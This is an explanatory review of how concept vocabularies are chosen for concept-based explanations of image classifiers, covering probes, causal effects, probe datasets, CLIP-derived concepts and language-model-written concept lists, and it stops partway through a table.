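# Choosing the Concepts for Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

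## What a concept vocabulary is and why it has to be chosen

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network's output in terms that people use, such as "gray hair" or "harbour", rather than the pixels or fragments of text that the network processes. Such explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make complex models understandable, and researchers have applied them mostly to image classifiers. These explanations can use only concepts from a limited list, which a person or a procedure has to choose beforehand.

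In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) used both pixels and concepts to explain a 50-layer network that classifies photographs of celebrities' faces as young or old. For the pixel explanation they used Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the image regions that count most towards the output. It highlighted the top of the head for a woman whom the network classed as young, the area around the eyes and one ear for a man, and part of the background for another woman. These maps show where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. The top of a head could count because of the colour of the hair, its thickness or the lighting. In their survey of the field, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of pixel explanations in general, that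 knowing which part of an image a network uses may not explain what it detects there.

For the concept explanation, an image generator redrew each face with one named property changed, and the researchers ran the classifier again. Adding glasses changed neither the man's classification nor the first woman's. Gray hair changed the man's to "old" but left the woman's as "young". Across 1,505 test faces without gray hair that the network had classed as young, the probability that gray hair alone would switch the output to "old" was 0.318, compared with 0.002 for glasses. The probability for gray hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. The generator may have inflated these figures because it drew gray hair comparatively badly, as Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, the preprint of the same article. Still, a person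 can understand, dispute and test the claim that this network treats gray hair as a sign of age, more so in men.

The researchers could make that claim because "gray hair" was one of the five concepts they had chosen, along with youth, gender, glasses and makeup. If the network also relied on wrinkles, an explanation built from those five concepts could not include them.

### Concepts, vocabularies and candidate lists

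Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) collects several definitions: anything that natural language can describe, a meaningful region of an image, or a logical predicate that gets its meaning from its relations to other predicates. A further definition counts only features that are important to the model's decision. This definition is awkward for choosing concepts, because it assumes that the network uses every concept, which is something the person choosing them needs to be able to question.

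Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) give a more neutral definition in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They treat a concept as a function that gives every possible input a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent and 1 means it is present. For "smiling", a beaming face gets 1, a stern face gets 0 and a half-smile gets something in between. The definition doesn't refer to the network, so a concept can be clear and still irrelevant to a given classifier. It also includes functions that nobody could name. Explanations need concepts that a person can name and recognise, which Poeta and colleagues call symbolic concepts.

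A vocabulary is the set of concepts that an explanation may use. Someone selects it from a larger set, called the candidate list. In the face example, the candidate list came with the training data. CelebA, the collection of more than 200,000 photographs on which the researchers trained the age classifier, has labels for 40 yes/no attributes, and the five concepts came from those 40.

According to *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, a good vocabulary should let users predict which concepts are active in an input, and then predict the output from those concepts. Someone who can make both predictions can simulate the network. A vocabulary can make the first prediction fail by containing concepts that people cannot recognise, or the second by omitting concepts on which the output depends.

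### How a concept becomes a direction inside a network

A network has no part labeled "gray hair", so researchers need a way to connect the term with the numbers inside the network. They usually start by cutting the network in two at some layer. Call the whole network f and an input x. The part before the cut, h, turns x into a long list of numbers, h(x), called the internal representation or the activations. The part after the cut, g, turns those numbers into the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)), or f = g∘h for short. The researcher chooses where to cut. When Bjøru and colleagues looked for concepts inside their attractiveness classifier, a second network trained on the same photographs, they cut it at the second-to-last convolutional layer because concepts are easier to separate in later layers.

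The second step is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that reads h(x) and predicts whether the concept is present. A researcher collects photographs of people with gray hair and photographs without it, passes them all through h, and fits a set of weights w and a constant β so that the sum

w · h(x) + β

comes out positive for the gray-haired faces and negative for the rest. Here w · h(x) means that each activation is multiplied by its own weight and the products added up. In the best-known version of the method, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes it, random images serve as the contrast to the concept's examples.

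Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has only two activations and that training yields w = (2, −1) and β = −1. A face with activations (3, 1) scores 2·3 − 1·1 − 1 = 4, so the probe classifies it as "gray hair". A face with activations (0, 2) scores −3, so the probe classifies it as "no gray hair". The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, called the concept direction. Moving a face's activations in this direction raises its score. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the procedure is the same.

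Some concepts cannot be separated linearly, and for those a researcher may need a non-linear probe, which does not yield a single direction. Any probe, however accurate, can show that h(x) contains information about gray hair, but testing whether g uses that information requires an importance score.

### Finished networks, bottleneck models and the scope of an explanation

Probing leaves the network unchanged and is called post-hoc because it explains the network after training has ended. The alternative is to build a network that has to make its predictions from concepts, called a concept bottleneck model. In the notation above, h then produces one number between 0 and 1 for each concept in the vocabulary, and g receives only those numbers. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on such models, gives the example of a network that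 recognises rooms. If the network wrongly gives "bed" a value of 0.8 for a picture of a living room, a user can set that value to 0 and correct the prediction without retraining the network.

An incomplete vocabulary causes different problems in the two designs. In a bottleneck model, either the missing information never reaches g and accuracy falls, or it leaks through the values of other concepts, which then no longer mean what their names suggest. A drop in accuracy at least warns the developer. A post-hoc explanation gives no such warning, because the choice of vocabulary doesn't affect the network's predictions. With the five face concepts, the classifier's accuracy of more than 80 percent would have been the same if the researchers had left out gray hair.

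Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single input, for example that the network would have classified this man's photograph as "old" if his hair had been gray. A global explanation describes a tendency across all inputs or a subgroup, such as the 519 men among the test faces. Scope affects how many concepts a vocabulary needs. Two or three concepts may be enough to explain one photograph, but the next may need different ones, and a vocabulary for the whole dataset has to include the concepts for both.

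### Why the vocabulary cannot hold everything

Including every concept to avoid omissions is impractical if every combination has to be checked. If each concept is either present or absent, n concepts allow 2^n descriptions of an input. Five concepts give 32, and all 40 CelebA attributes give about 1.1 trillion. To check every combination for one photograph, a researcher would have to redraw and reclassify the face that many times, which would take about 35 years at a thousand images per second.

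It is possible to check only some of the combinations. Changing the 40 attributes one at a time takes 40 redrawn images, and changing them in pairs takes another 780. But this misses effects that appear only in larger combinations, and concepts do interact. In the study by Bjøru and colleagues, the classifier still labelled one woman "young" when the generator only aged her face. It labelled her "old" when the generator also added glasses, although adding glasses alone changed almost nobody's classification.

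Their method also needs a causal model, whose complexity grows even faster. The model specifies which concepts influence which others in the world, so that making a person older also makes gray hair more likely. In their model, gray hair depends on age and gender. Those two have four joint values, and a rule for gray hair must assign yes or no to each, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. A third influence would raise the number to 256 and a fourth to 65,536. Bjøru and colleagues say they used only some of the 40 attributes to keep this model manageable.

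Other methods face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) starts from a general-purpose list and prunes it to 1,500 concepts as an intermediate step. The final vocabulary has to be large enough to explain most cases of the behaviour, but small enough for a computer to enumerate the explanations within a time limit.

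Labels cost money as well, since a probe needs examples that someone has marked as having the concept or lacking it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) paid people $12 an hour to look for concepts in images, and those with 32 concepts to check took a median of 46.2 seconds per image. At that pace, labelling 200,000 photographs for 40 attributes would take roughly 3,200 hours and cost about $38,500. Labelling them for the 1,197 concepts of Broden, a labelled image collection that many explanation methods have used, would cost more than $1.1 million. These estimates cover labelling each photograph only once, and people in the study missed over two-fifths of the concepts present. Given these costs, it is unsurprising that Ramaswamy and colleagues found very few large labelled collections to choose from, and that Knab and colleagues still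 describe full concept labels as rare in practice. Cheaper sources of labels now exist, including models trained on images paired with text, but they introduce errors of their own.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations on 125 readers recruited online. Each reader was given one kind of explanation, which used either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example images without concepts. Readers in the concept groups marked which concepts they could see in an image and then guessed the network's output.

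| Concepts to check | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

People with 32 concepts spent longer on each image but less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds compared with 2.2, and they overlooked more. The additional concepts also didn't help them guess the output. When asked how long an explanation they would like, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 percent chose 64. Methods at the time used between 112 and 1,197 concepts, and one explanation of why a network had labelled a picture "bedroom" had 37 weighted terms, including "drinking-glass" and "telephone".

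Individual scores in the study varied widely, and the participants knew little about machine learning. A developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. The study also tested the length of a single explanation, not the size of the vocabulary behind it. Readers' patience limits how many concepts an explanation can show, but a method could search 500 and display the best eight. The number it can search is limited by computation and the price of labels.

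### The question that remains

Some selection is therefore unavoidable. Bjøru and colleagues argue that the vocabulary should include the concepts that change the network's output when they are altered. It should not reflect anyone's expectations about which concepts ought to matter, because a list based on those expectations could hide the unwanted behaviour that an explanation is supposed to expose. This standard is hard to meet because researchers have to test concepts to learn which ones change the output, and testing them all is infeasible. For their own demonstration, Bjøru and colleagues used a simpler rule and chose the attributes that correlated most strongly with the one the classifier was predicting.

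The December 2025 preprint ends with two suggestions for choosing concepts better. The first is to compare importance scores across a larger set of predefined concepts and use the comparison to guide the selection. The second is to use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to represent another network's activations with only a few active units at a time, to propose concepts without preconceptions about what is important. The researchers add that an automated method could judge proposed concepts by how well they approximate the original network and by whether changing them is likely to change its output. They leave all of this to future work, and the journal version of February 2026 repeats both suggestions without testing them.

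Each suggestion also has a weakness. Importance scores can rank only concepts that someone has already listed and, usually, labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list, but its units have no names, and some may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

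## How the choice of concepts changes the explanation

An explanation can't include a concept that was left out of the vocabulary. Leaving a concept out can also change the scores of the remaining concepts, sometimes enough to make the explanation of the network wrong.

### What happens to an omitted concept

Bjøru and colleagues treat an input x, such as a photograph, as the product of two groups of causes. The concepts in the vocabulary form one group, z. Everything else that shapes the picture, including the background and any concept that nobody listed, goes into a remainder, w. A function α turns the two into the photograph, and the network f turns the photograph into a prediction ŷ:

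x = α(z, w) and ŷ = f(x)

To find out how a concept affects the network's output, a researcher changes its value in z, keeps w fixed, generates the new photograph with α and runs the network on it. The result is correct only if changing z in the world would leave w unchanged. Bjøru and colleagues therefore assume that z and w are independent, meaning that the listed concepts carry no information about the unlisted ones.

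Faces rarely satisfy this assumption. Suppose the vocabulary contains "young" but not "gray hair", so gray hair belongs to w. According to the causal model that the researchers fitted to the CelebA photographs, 22.6 percent of older men and 0.4 percent of younger men have gray hair. For women, the figures are 7.5 and 0.1 percent. The effect of changing a face from young to old therefore depends on α. If α keeps w fixed, the face ages but the hair keeps its colour, so the test cannot reveal that the network relies on gray hair. If α has learned from photographs in which gray hair mostly comes with age, it may also turn the hair gray. The network then responds to both changes, and the explanation attributes the whole response to "young".

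Bjøru and colleagues consider the second outcome plausible for the generator they used, an image-editing network called StarGAN. During training, separate classifiers check whether each edited photograph shows the requested concepts. If the only classifier checks for age, the generator can make a face look old by giving it gray hair. If "gray hair" is also in the vocabulary, a second classifier checks for it, and training penalises edits that confuse the two. The researchers also simplified w by replacing it with the entire original photograph. This breaks the independence assumption because the photograph also contains the listed concepts. They relied on training to make the generator overwrite the old values, and inspected samples to see whether it did.

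A small calculation shows how much of one concept's effect can end up in another's score. Suppose, for illustration, that an old face raises a network's score for "old" by 0.5, that gray hair raises it by 0.3, and that half the men in the data are old. Someone who lists only "old" compares the average score of old men with that of young men. Gray hair is more common among the old men by 0.226 − 0.004 = 0.222, so the comparison gives

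0.5 + 0.3 × 0.222 ≈ 0.57

The error is small because most old men in CelebA do not have gray hair. Someone else lists only "gray hair". About 98 percent of the gray-haired men are old, compared with 44 percent of the others, a difference of 0.545, and this comparison gives

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.545 ≈ 0.57

Gray hair's score is now nearly twice what it should be. The size of the distortion depends on how much the network relies on the omitted concept and how well the listed concept predicts the omitted one.

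The two results also differ in meaning. Age causes gray hair, so 0.57 is a fair estimate of how much ageing would change the score, including through gray hair. Dyeing a young man's hair gray would not make him older, so it would add only 0.3, not 0.57.

Concept directions have the same problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for "horse" and collected photographs without horses that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to tell those photographs from other horseless ones. Across 148 concepts, the second probes detected the concept with 74 percent accuracy on average, even though their training data contained no examples of it. Ordinary probes reached 81 percent, and guessing would give 50. The two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction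 and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of only 0.44. Part of the similarity comes from the design, since the first probe was used to select images for the second. Even so, a probe can evidently be accurate for "horse" by detecting things that tend to accompany horses.

The risk grows when the classifier and the generator learn from the same photographs, as they did in the CelebA study. If two properties that are unrelated in the world often appear together in those photographs, the classifier may rely on that correlation, and the generator may change both properties when it is meant to change only the listed one. The explanation would then attribute the combined effect to the listed property and hide the kind of accidental shortcut that people most want to find.

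Omitting a concept can also make a listed concept look less important than it is. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of whether language models explain their own answers faithfully, measures a concept's effect by changing it in a question. If a person's race correlates with their name in the training text, a model may infer the race from the name after the researchers delete it. The answer may then stay the same, making race appear not to matter. Replacing the race with another is less risky than deleting it, because the model can use the stated race.

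### Choosing concepts by their correlation with a label

For each of their two classifiers, Bjøru and colleagues chose the CelebA attributes that correlated most strongly with the label the classifier was learning to predict. The list for attractiveness included makeup, smiling and the shapes of noses and eyebrows. They put all the other attributes into w.

Selecting concepts by their correlation with the label partly follows the rule against selecting by expectation, since nobody has to say what ought to matter. But it assumes that the network has learned the associations in its labels. The framework distinguishes the label, which describes the person in the photograph, from the prediction, which the network produces. A network may ignore a strongly correlated concept because it has better evidence, or it may use a feature that correlates only weakly with the label across the whole dataset.

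Correlation put both makeup and gray hair on the list of concepts for age, but only gray hair had much effect by itself. Adding gray hair often switched the prediction from "young" to "old", while adding glasses almost never did, and removing makeup had a 0.000 probability of doing so. Glasses may matter in combination with other concepts. Gray hair switched the prediction for 81.4 percent of the men wearing glasses and 55.9 percent of those without them, although only 43 of the men wore glasses.

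The researchers did not test the attributes they left out, so it is unknown whether the network also used something that the correlations missed. They could have correlated each attribute with the network's predictions instead of the labels with almost no extra work. That would have been closer to their aim, but even a network that uses only wrinkles will predict "old" more often for people with gray hair, because they tend to have more wrinkles.

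### Direct effects depend on the list

The direct effect of a concept is the change in the output when the concept changes and all the other listed concepts stay the same. *Walk the Talk?* defines a concept's effect this way, and so does *MCCE* (2024), which proposes a method for estimating causal effects when some concepts are missing from the data. The total effect also includes any change in the output caused by other concepts that change as a result.

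Bjøru and colleagues illustrate the difference with three vocabularies for the same photographs. The network and the total effect of age on its prediction are the same in all three cases. If "young" is the only concept, the entire effect counts as direct. If gray hair and glasses are also listed, part of the effect passes through them and the direct effect shrinks. If the vocabulary contains every visible feature that age can alter, the direct effect is zero, because a photograph shows age only through such features.

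The researchers measured how links between concepts change the estimated importance of makeup. Their causal model for attractiveness lets makeup change whether a nose looks pointy and whether eyebrows look arched. Among young women without makeup whom the classifier had rated unattractive, the probability that makeup would switch the rating was 0.410 with these links and 0.353 without them. A pointy nose alone switched the rating with a probability of 0.350 among young women who lacked one, which helps explain the gap. The exact strength of the links is uncertain, but every model with the same links that fitted the data put the probability for makeup between 0.401 and 0.442. Ignoring the links therefore made makeup look less important than it was in any of these models.

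Age's overall score was similar whether the concepts were treated as unconnected or causally linked (0.972 against 0.966), but the choice mattered more in individual cases. The classifier still labelled one woman "young" when only her face was aged, so treating the concepts as unconnected gave age a score of zero for her. The causal model gave 0.121, because growing old might also have given her gray hair or glasses, and either would have changed the prediction.

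The makeup comparison changes the links between concepts but keeps the vocabulary fixed, so it doesn't test whether total effects depend on the vocabulary. The argument that they don't requires a correct causal model and an α that changes a concept's unlisted consequences along with the concept. If "gray hair" isn't listed, a generator that ages a face without changing its hair colour will miss part of age's total effect. The causal model also involves judgement. The researchers used a language model to decide which concepts cause which, and they made age and gender independent, although the two correlate in CelebA, because they considered that correlation an accident of the dataset. Total effects are still the better basis for comparing vocabularies, but using them makes the explanation depend less on the list of concepts and more on the causal model.

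### What changing the probe dataset does

Researchers often use whatever concepts come with a labelled image collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how this affects explanations. They explained one network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two probe datasets, the collections of examples on which a method locates and scores concepts. The two datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are part of Broden, the labelled collection described earlier.

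Their simplest method fitted a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the network's predictions, with a penalty that favoured short explanations. These were some of the most heavily weighted concepts:

| Scene predicted | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
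| Conference room | swivel chair, table, microphone, chair, document | bench, napkin, plate, candle, table |

Two other methods also gave inconsistent results. One labels each neuron with the concept that activates it most, and it gave roughly half of the 123 neurons it labelled very different names in the two datasets. For example, it labelled neuron 239 "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 mismatched neurons listed in the appendix responded strongly to both of their labels, so neurons that respond to more than one concept explain few of these mismatches. For the other method, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a direction for each of 32 concepts in each dataset. The directions separated images with and without each concept well, but the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.09.

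The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the two datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. To measure how well each dataset matched the network's training images, the researchers retrained the network's last layer on each dataset to reproduce the original predictions. Agreement was 75.7 percent with ADE20k and 63.7 percent with Pascal, even though the retrained layer could use all the network's visual features. An explanation restricted to labelled concepts has less information to draw on than that layer. The researchers recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training data.

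Random sampling also adds some disagreement. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a concept direction is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples used to fit it. More examples would reduce that variance, but not the disagreement caused by differences between datasets, such as those between the bedroom images in Pascal and ADE20k.

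Ramaswamy and colleagues next asked whether the concepts were easier to learn than the scenes they were used to explain. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts and scored them by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks true examples above others, adjusted for how common the true examples are. The median was 7.6 percent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3 percent for features of the birds and 65.9 percent for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, but the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9 percent for "toilet" to 9.6 percent for "screen door".

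The researchers argue that explanations should use only easily learned concepts, because a network that cannot recognise screen doors is unlikely to use them to recognise bathrooms. This rule is a little too strict, since many weak clues can add up to a reliable decision, and some concepts may have been hard to learn only because they had little more than ten examples. But a large weight on a hard-to-learn concept is a reason to suspect that it is standing in for something nobody listed.

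Their third finding was that people can handle only a limited number of concepts, so they recommended explanations with fewer than 32. They had made the task fairly easy by having readers choose among four scenes and by using only images for which correctly identifying the concepts would lead to the network's answer. Even so, readers given concepts did barely better than those who saw only example images. The readers who saw only examples were right 60.0 percent of the time and took 11.6 seconds per image.

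### What later work found

Later studies have reduced the disagreement between probe datasets without removing it. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal with 730 concepts and 50 scenes. The study ranked the concepts by importance and measured how far the important ones moved when the dataset changed, as a fraction of the list's length. TCAV, a widely used method, scores a concept by how the output responds to movement along the concept's direction. Its average shift was 0.41, or about 300 places. The shift was the same for a method that used human labels, so better labels would not have solved the problem. For two methods that recognise concepts with a model trained on images and text, the shifts were 0.32 and 0.33.

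Their own method shifted by 0.19, or about 140 places. It also uses an image-and-text model, but it estimates how uncertain each concept's activation is and pushes the scores of uncertain concepts towards zero. Some of the improvement therefore comes from giving almost no weight to concepts that are rare or absent in the probe dataset. A near-zero score for such a concept means that there is too little data to tell whether the network uses it.

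Piratla and colleagues also showed mathematically how a poor list misleads ordinary methods. Suppose the output depends on a single feature u that isn't on the list. The list has two concepts, both consisting almost entirely of an irrelevant feature v:

c₁ = 0.02u + 0.98v and c₂ = 0.01u + 0.99v

A method that looks for the weighted sum closest to the output will find 99c₁ − 98c₂, which equals u exactly because the irrelevant parts cancel. It therefore gives very large scores to two concepts that are almost unrelated to the output. A list of concepts that is too long causes a different error. If only one concept is relevant, the probability that an ordinary method ranks it first falls exponentially as the list grows. In an experiment with 12 concepts about cars and planes, adding up to 50 animal concepts pushed the relevant concepts down the rankings of two existing methods, while the new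 method kept them near the top.

Using more concepts does not always make an explanation more accurate, even when the method finds the concepts itself. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) increased the number of concepts for six such methods. Two improved steadily and then levelled off. The other four improved only slightly or became worse on at least one measure.

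Researchers have not settled on 32 as the maximum number of concepts to show people, either. *Clarity* (2026) describes a study in which people saw up to 70 concepts when judging whether a model was correct. The study's designers chose that limit to avoid overwhelming participants. The two limits apply to different tasks, though, because participants in this study did not have to tick off each concept, and colours showed which ones supported the prediction.

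### Preconceptions and suspicions

The argument for ignoring expectations is that a list of concepts based on them can hide unwanted behaviour. Bjøru and colleagues add that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it matches what they already believe, so a biased list can produce explanations that nobody questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a similar limit for probes, which can find only concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to collect examples of.

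Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images switched more than 85 percent of them to the pre-puberty class. When the tag was among the concepts, TCAV scores revealed this reliance. When the list contained only medical concepts, their scores in the flawed network did not differ significantly from those in a sound one, so someone reading the scores would have had no reason to look for the tag.

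The same experiment supports the opposite view, that an auditor sometimes has to start with a suspicion. The researchers asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a network that classified dog breeds. They warned some of them beforehand that the network might rely on an irrelevant signal. Among people who saw TCAV scores for a flawed network, the median rating was 3 without the warning and 2 with it. People who saw only predictions gave the flawed network a 4 in both cases. Of the three kinds of explanation in the study, only TCAV led people to reject the flawed network, and only when they had been warned.

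An auditor who wants to know whether an age classifier treats men and women differently has to include gender as a concept. Bjøru and colleagues could report that gray hair affected men's classifications more than women's only because gender was one of their concepts. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for sparse autoencoders, distinguishes tasks where the concepts are known beforehand and serve as inputs from tasks where researchers hope to discover the concepts. An audit for gender bias is of the first kind, and a search for unexpected shortcuts is of the second.

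Researchers can follow the rule against expectations and still name their suspicions if they add concepts based on suspicion but never remove any based on expectation. A long and fairly neutral list can cover many suspicions at once. Piratla and colleagues searched 2,020 words for irrelevant features that an image classifier was known to associate with 40 kinds of object, such as doors with doormats. Their method ranked the feature among the top 10 words for 25 of the objects and among the top 50 for 36. However, the words came from the notes of people who had been studying such features, so the list was likely to include the ones being sought.

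Adding a concept also has drawbacks, because it complicates the causal model and can change the direct effects of the other concepts. Including a suspected concept doesn't ensure that a method will detect the network's reliance on it. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV struggled to reveal a network's reliance on background blur even when blur was on the list of concepts. A direction labelled "gender" may partly represent makeup or hair length. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers rarely question the directions they have named themselves, though they often scrutinise those that an algorithm has found without labels.

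## Where lists of candidate concepts come from

Researchers usually take candidate concepts from labelled datasets, experts' diagnostic criteria, image captions or language models. Candidates can also come from the network's own activations, if a sparse autoencoder can extract them. Concepts from datasets and experts normally need labelled images before researchers can find their directions. A model trained on both images and text can produce a direction from a word alone, so lists drawn from captions and language models can run to thousands of concepts.

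### Labelled datasets and experts' criteria

The makers of a labelled dataset choose properties and mark which images have them. Anyone who reuses the dataset gets both the concept names and the examples needed to train probes. Besides CelebA and Broden, researchers often use CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, such as a blue wing or a spotted head. These attributes describe only the bird, not the water or branches behind it, so an explanation built from them could not include the sea, even if a classifier used it to recognise gulls.

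Reusing existing labels requires no new labelling, but directions trained on them may not identify the concepts accurately in other images. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained directions for the colours, shapes and textures on visually different images, such as abstract patterns. The directions identified concepts with 98 percent accuracy on those images but 77 percent on the shapes. A bottleneck model built on the directions still classified every shape correctly, because its last layer had learned to classify shapes from the wrong concept values. When the researchers replaced that layer with one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21 percent.

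Without concept labels for the new images, a researcher can still check the borrowed directions by training a simple classifier to tell the borrowed dataset's images from the new ones. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less the borrowed directions can be trusted. In the experiment with shapes, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors.

Lists based on experts' criteria are shorter. Dermatologists assess a mole partly by whether its network of pigment is irregular, and radiologists grade an arthritic knee by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A researcher can use such criteria as concepts whose meanings are already agreed, and a doctor can then compare the network's reasons with accepted practice. This approach takes up experts' time, since they may have to label the images as well as name the concepts. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) add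 in *Concepts from Representations* that lists made by hand may not cover everything relevant.

Lists from this source are also the most shaped by preconceptions, because they contain what doctors look for. In the bone-age experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations based on a list of medical concepts did not show that the network relied on a hospital tag.

### How a word becomes a direction without labelled images

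CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both produce vectors, called embeddings, with the same number of dimensions. Training brings the embedding of each image close to that of its caption. A researcher can therefore get a direction for "gray hair" by passing a caption such as "a photo of a person with gray hair" through the text encoder. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses several captions for each concept, averages their embeddings and scales the average to length 1. The activation strength of the concept in an image is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and this direction.

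Image and caption embeddings occupy separate cones, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of embeddings from a collection of captioned photographs. Two images usually had a clearly positive similarity, as did two captions, but the similarity between an image and a caption was closer to zero.

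Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first two are 0.9 and 0 for every image, and 0 and 0.9 for every caption. The third is 0.4 for gray hair and −0.4 for brown hair. A photograph of gray hair is (0.9, 0, 0.4) and the words "gray hair" are (0, 0.9, 0.4). Their cosine similarity is only 0.16, whereas photographs of gray and brown hair have a similarity of 0.67. The average image is (0.9, 0, 0) and the average caption is (0, 0.9, 0). Subtracting the average image from the gray-hair photograph and the average caption from the words "gray hair" leaves (0, 0, 0.4) for both, which raises their similarity to 1.

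This correction is called mean-centering. Bhalla and colleagues compute

image: normalise(E_img(x) − μ_img) and concept: normalise(E_txt(c) − μ_txt)

where E_img and E_txt are the two encoders, μ_img is the average embedding of a large set of photographs, μ_txt is the average over all the concepts in the list, and "normalise" scales a vector to length 1. Their results became worse on all three of their measures when they left the correction out. Because μ_txt is an average over the list, each concept's direction depends slightly on which other concepts are on it. With thousands of concepts, adding one hardly matters, but with five it could.

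The network to be explained is usually not CLIP. In that case, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* fits a linear map from the network's activations h(x) to CLIP's image embeddings. It chooses a matrix W and a vector d that minimise the average of

‖W·h(x) + d − E_img(x)‖²

over the training images. Fitting the map takes images but no concept labels, and a second map runs in the opposite direction. The method depends on the two models representing similar things. If the network detects a property that CLIP ignores, no caption will produce a direction for it.

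CLIP also makes mistakes, and they tend to be consistent, which matters more than how many there are. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on their artificial shapes after randomly changing a quarter of the correct concept labels. The model still identified concepts with 98 percent accuracy, because random errors cancel out over many images. With labels from CLIP, accuracy was 56 percent. The loss may be smaller on ordinary images, since shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs CLIP learned from. But if the labeling model marks a boat wherever there is water, collecting more images will not correct the direction for "boat".

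### Frequent words from captions

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, describes a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept directions, with no negative weights. To find candidate concepts, the researchers counted the words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset used to train many versions of CLIP. They removed sexual and other unsuitable material, along with any concept whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another's. They also removed any phrase whose embedding was that similar to the average of its two words' embeddings. They kept the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common phrases that remained.

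Such a list needs no labels or experts, and it is the same for every classifier. It can contain concepts that few people would think to propose for a particular task. SpLiCE described one photograph partly as a "macro shot" and another as "blackandwhite bw", which describe the photography rather than the objects shown. It also exposed a bias in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts in the class "woman". For "man", the only items of clothing among the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers found that at least 70 of the 600 images in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. The concept rankings are based on activation strengths, so they do not establish that a classifier trained on the images uses swimwear to recognise women.

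This approach is based on the assumption that common words are the ones that matter, so a medical sign that rarely appears in web captions would be missing. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that LAION has its own biases and may not include everything CLIP represents. The two-word limit also excludes many species names, such as "red-breasted merganser". Adding the class names of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many animal species, considerably improved SpLiCE's accuracy on that dataset.

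### Lists written by a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write their list of candidate concepts. For every class, they asked for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Each prompt included two worked examples. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. For "scuba diver", GPT-3 listed a mask and breathing apparatus, a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank.

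The raw list is messy, so the researchers applied five filters in a fixed order. CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, began with 177 concepts:

| Filter removes concepts that are | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
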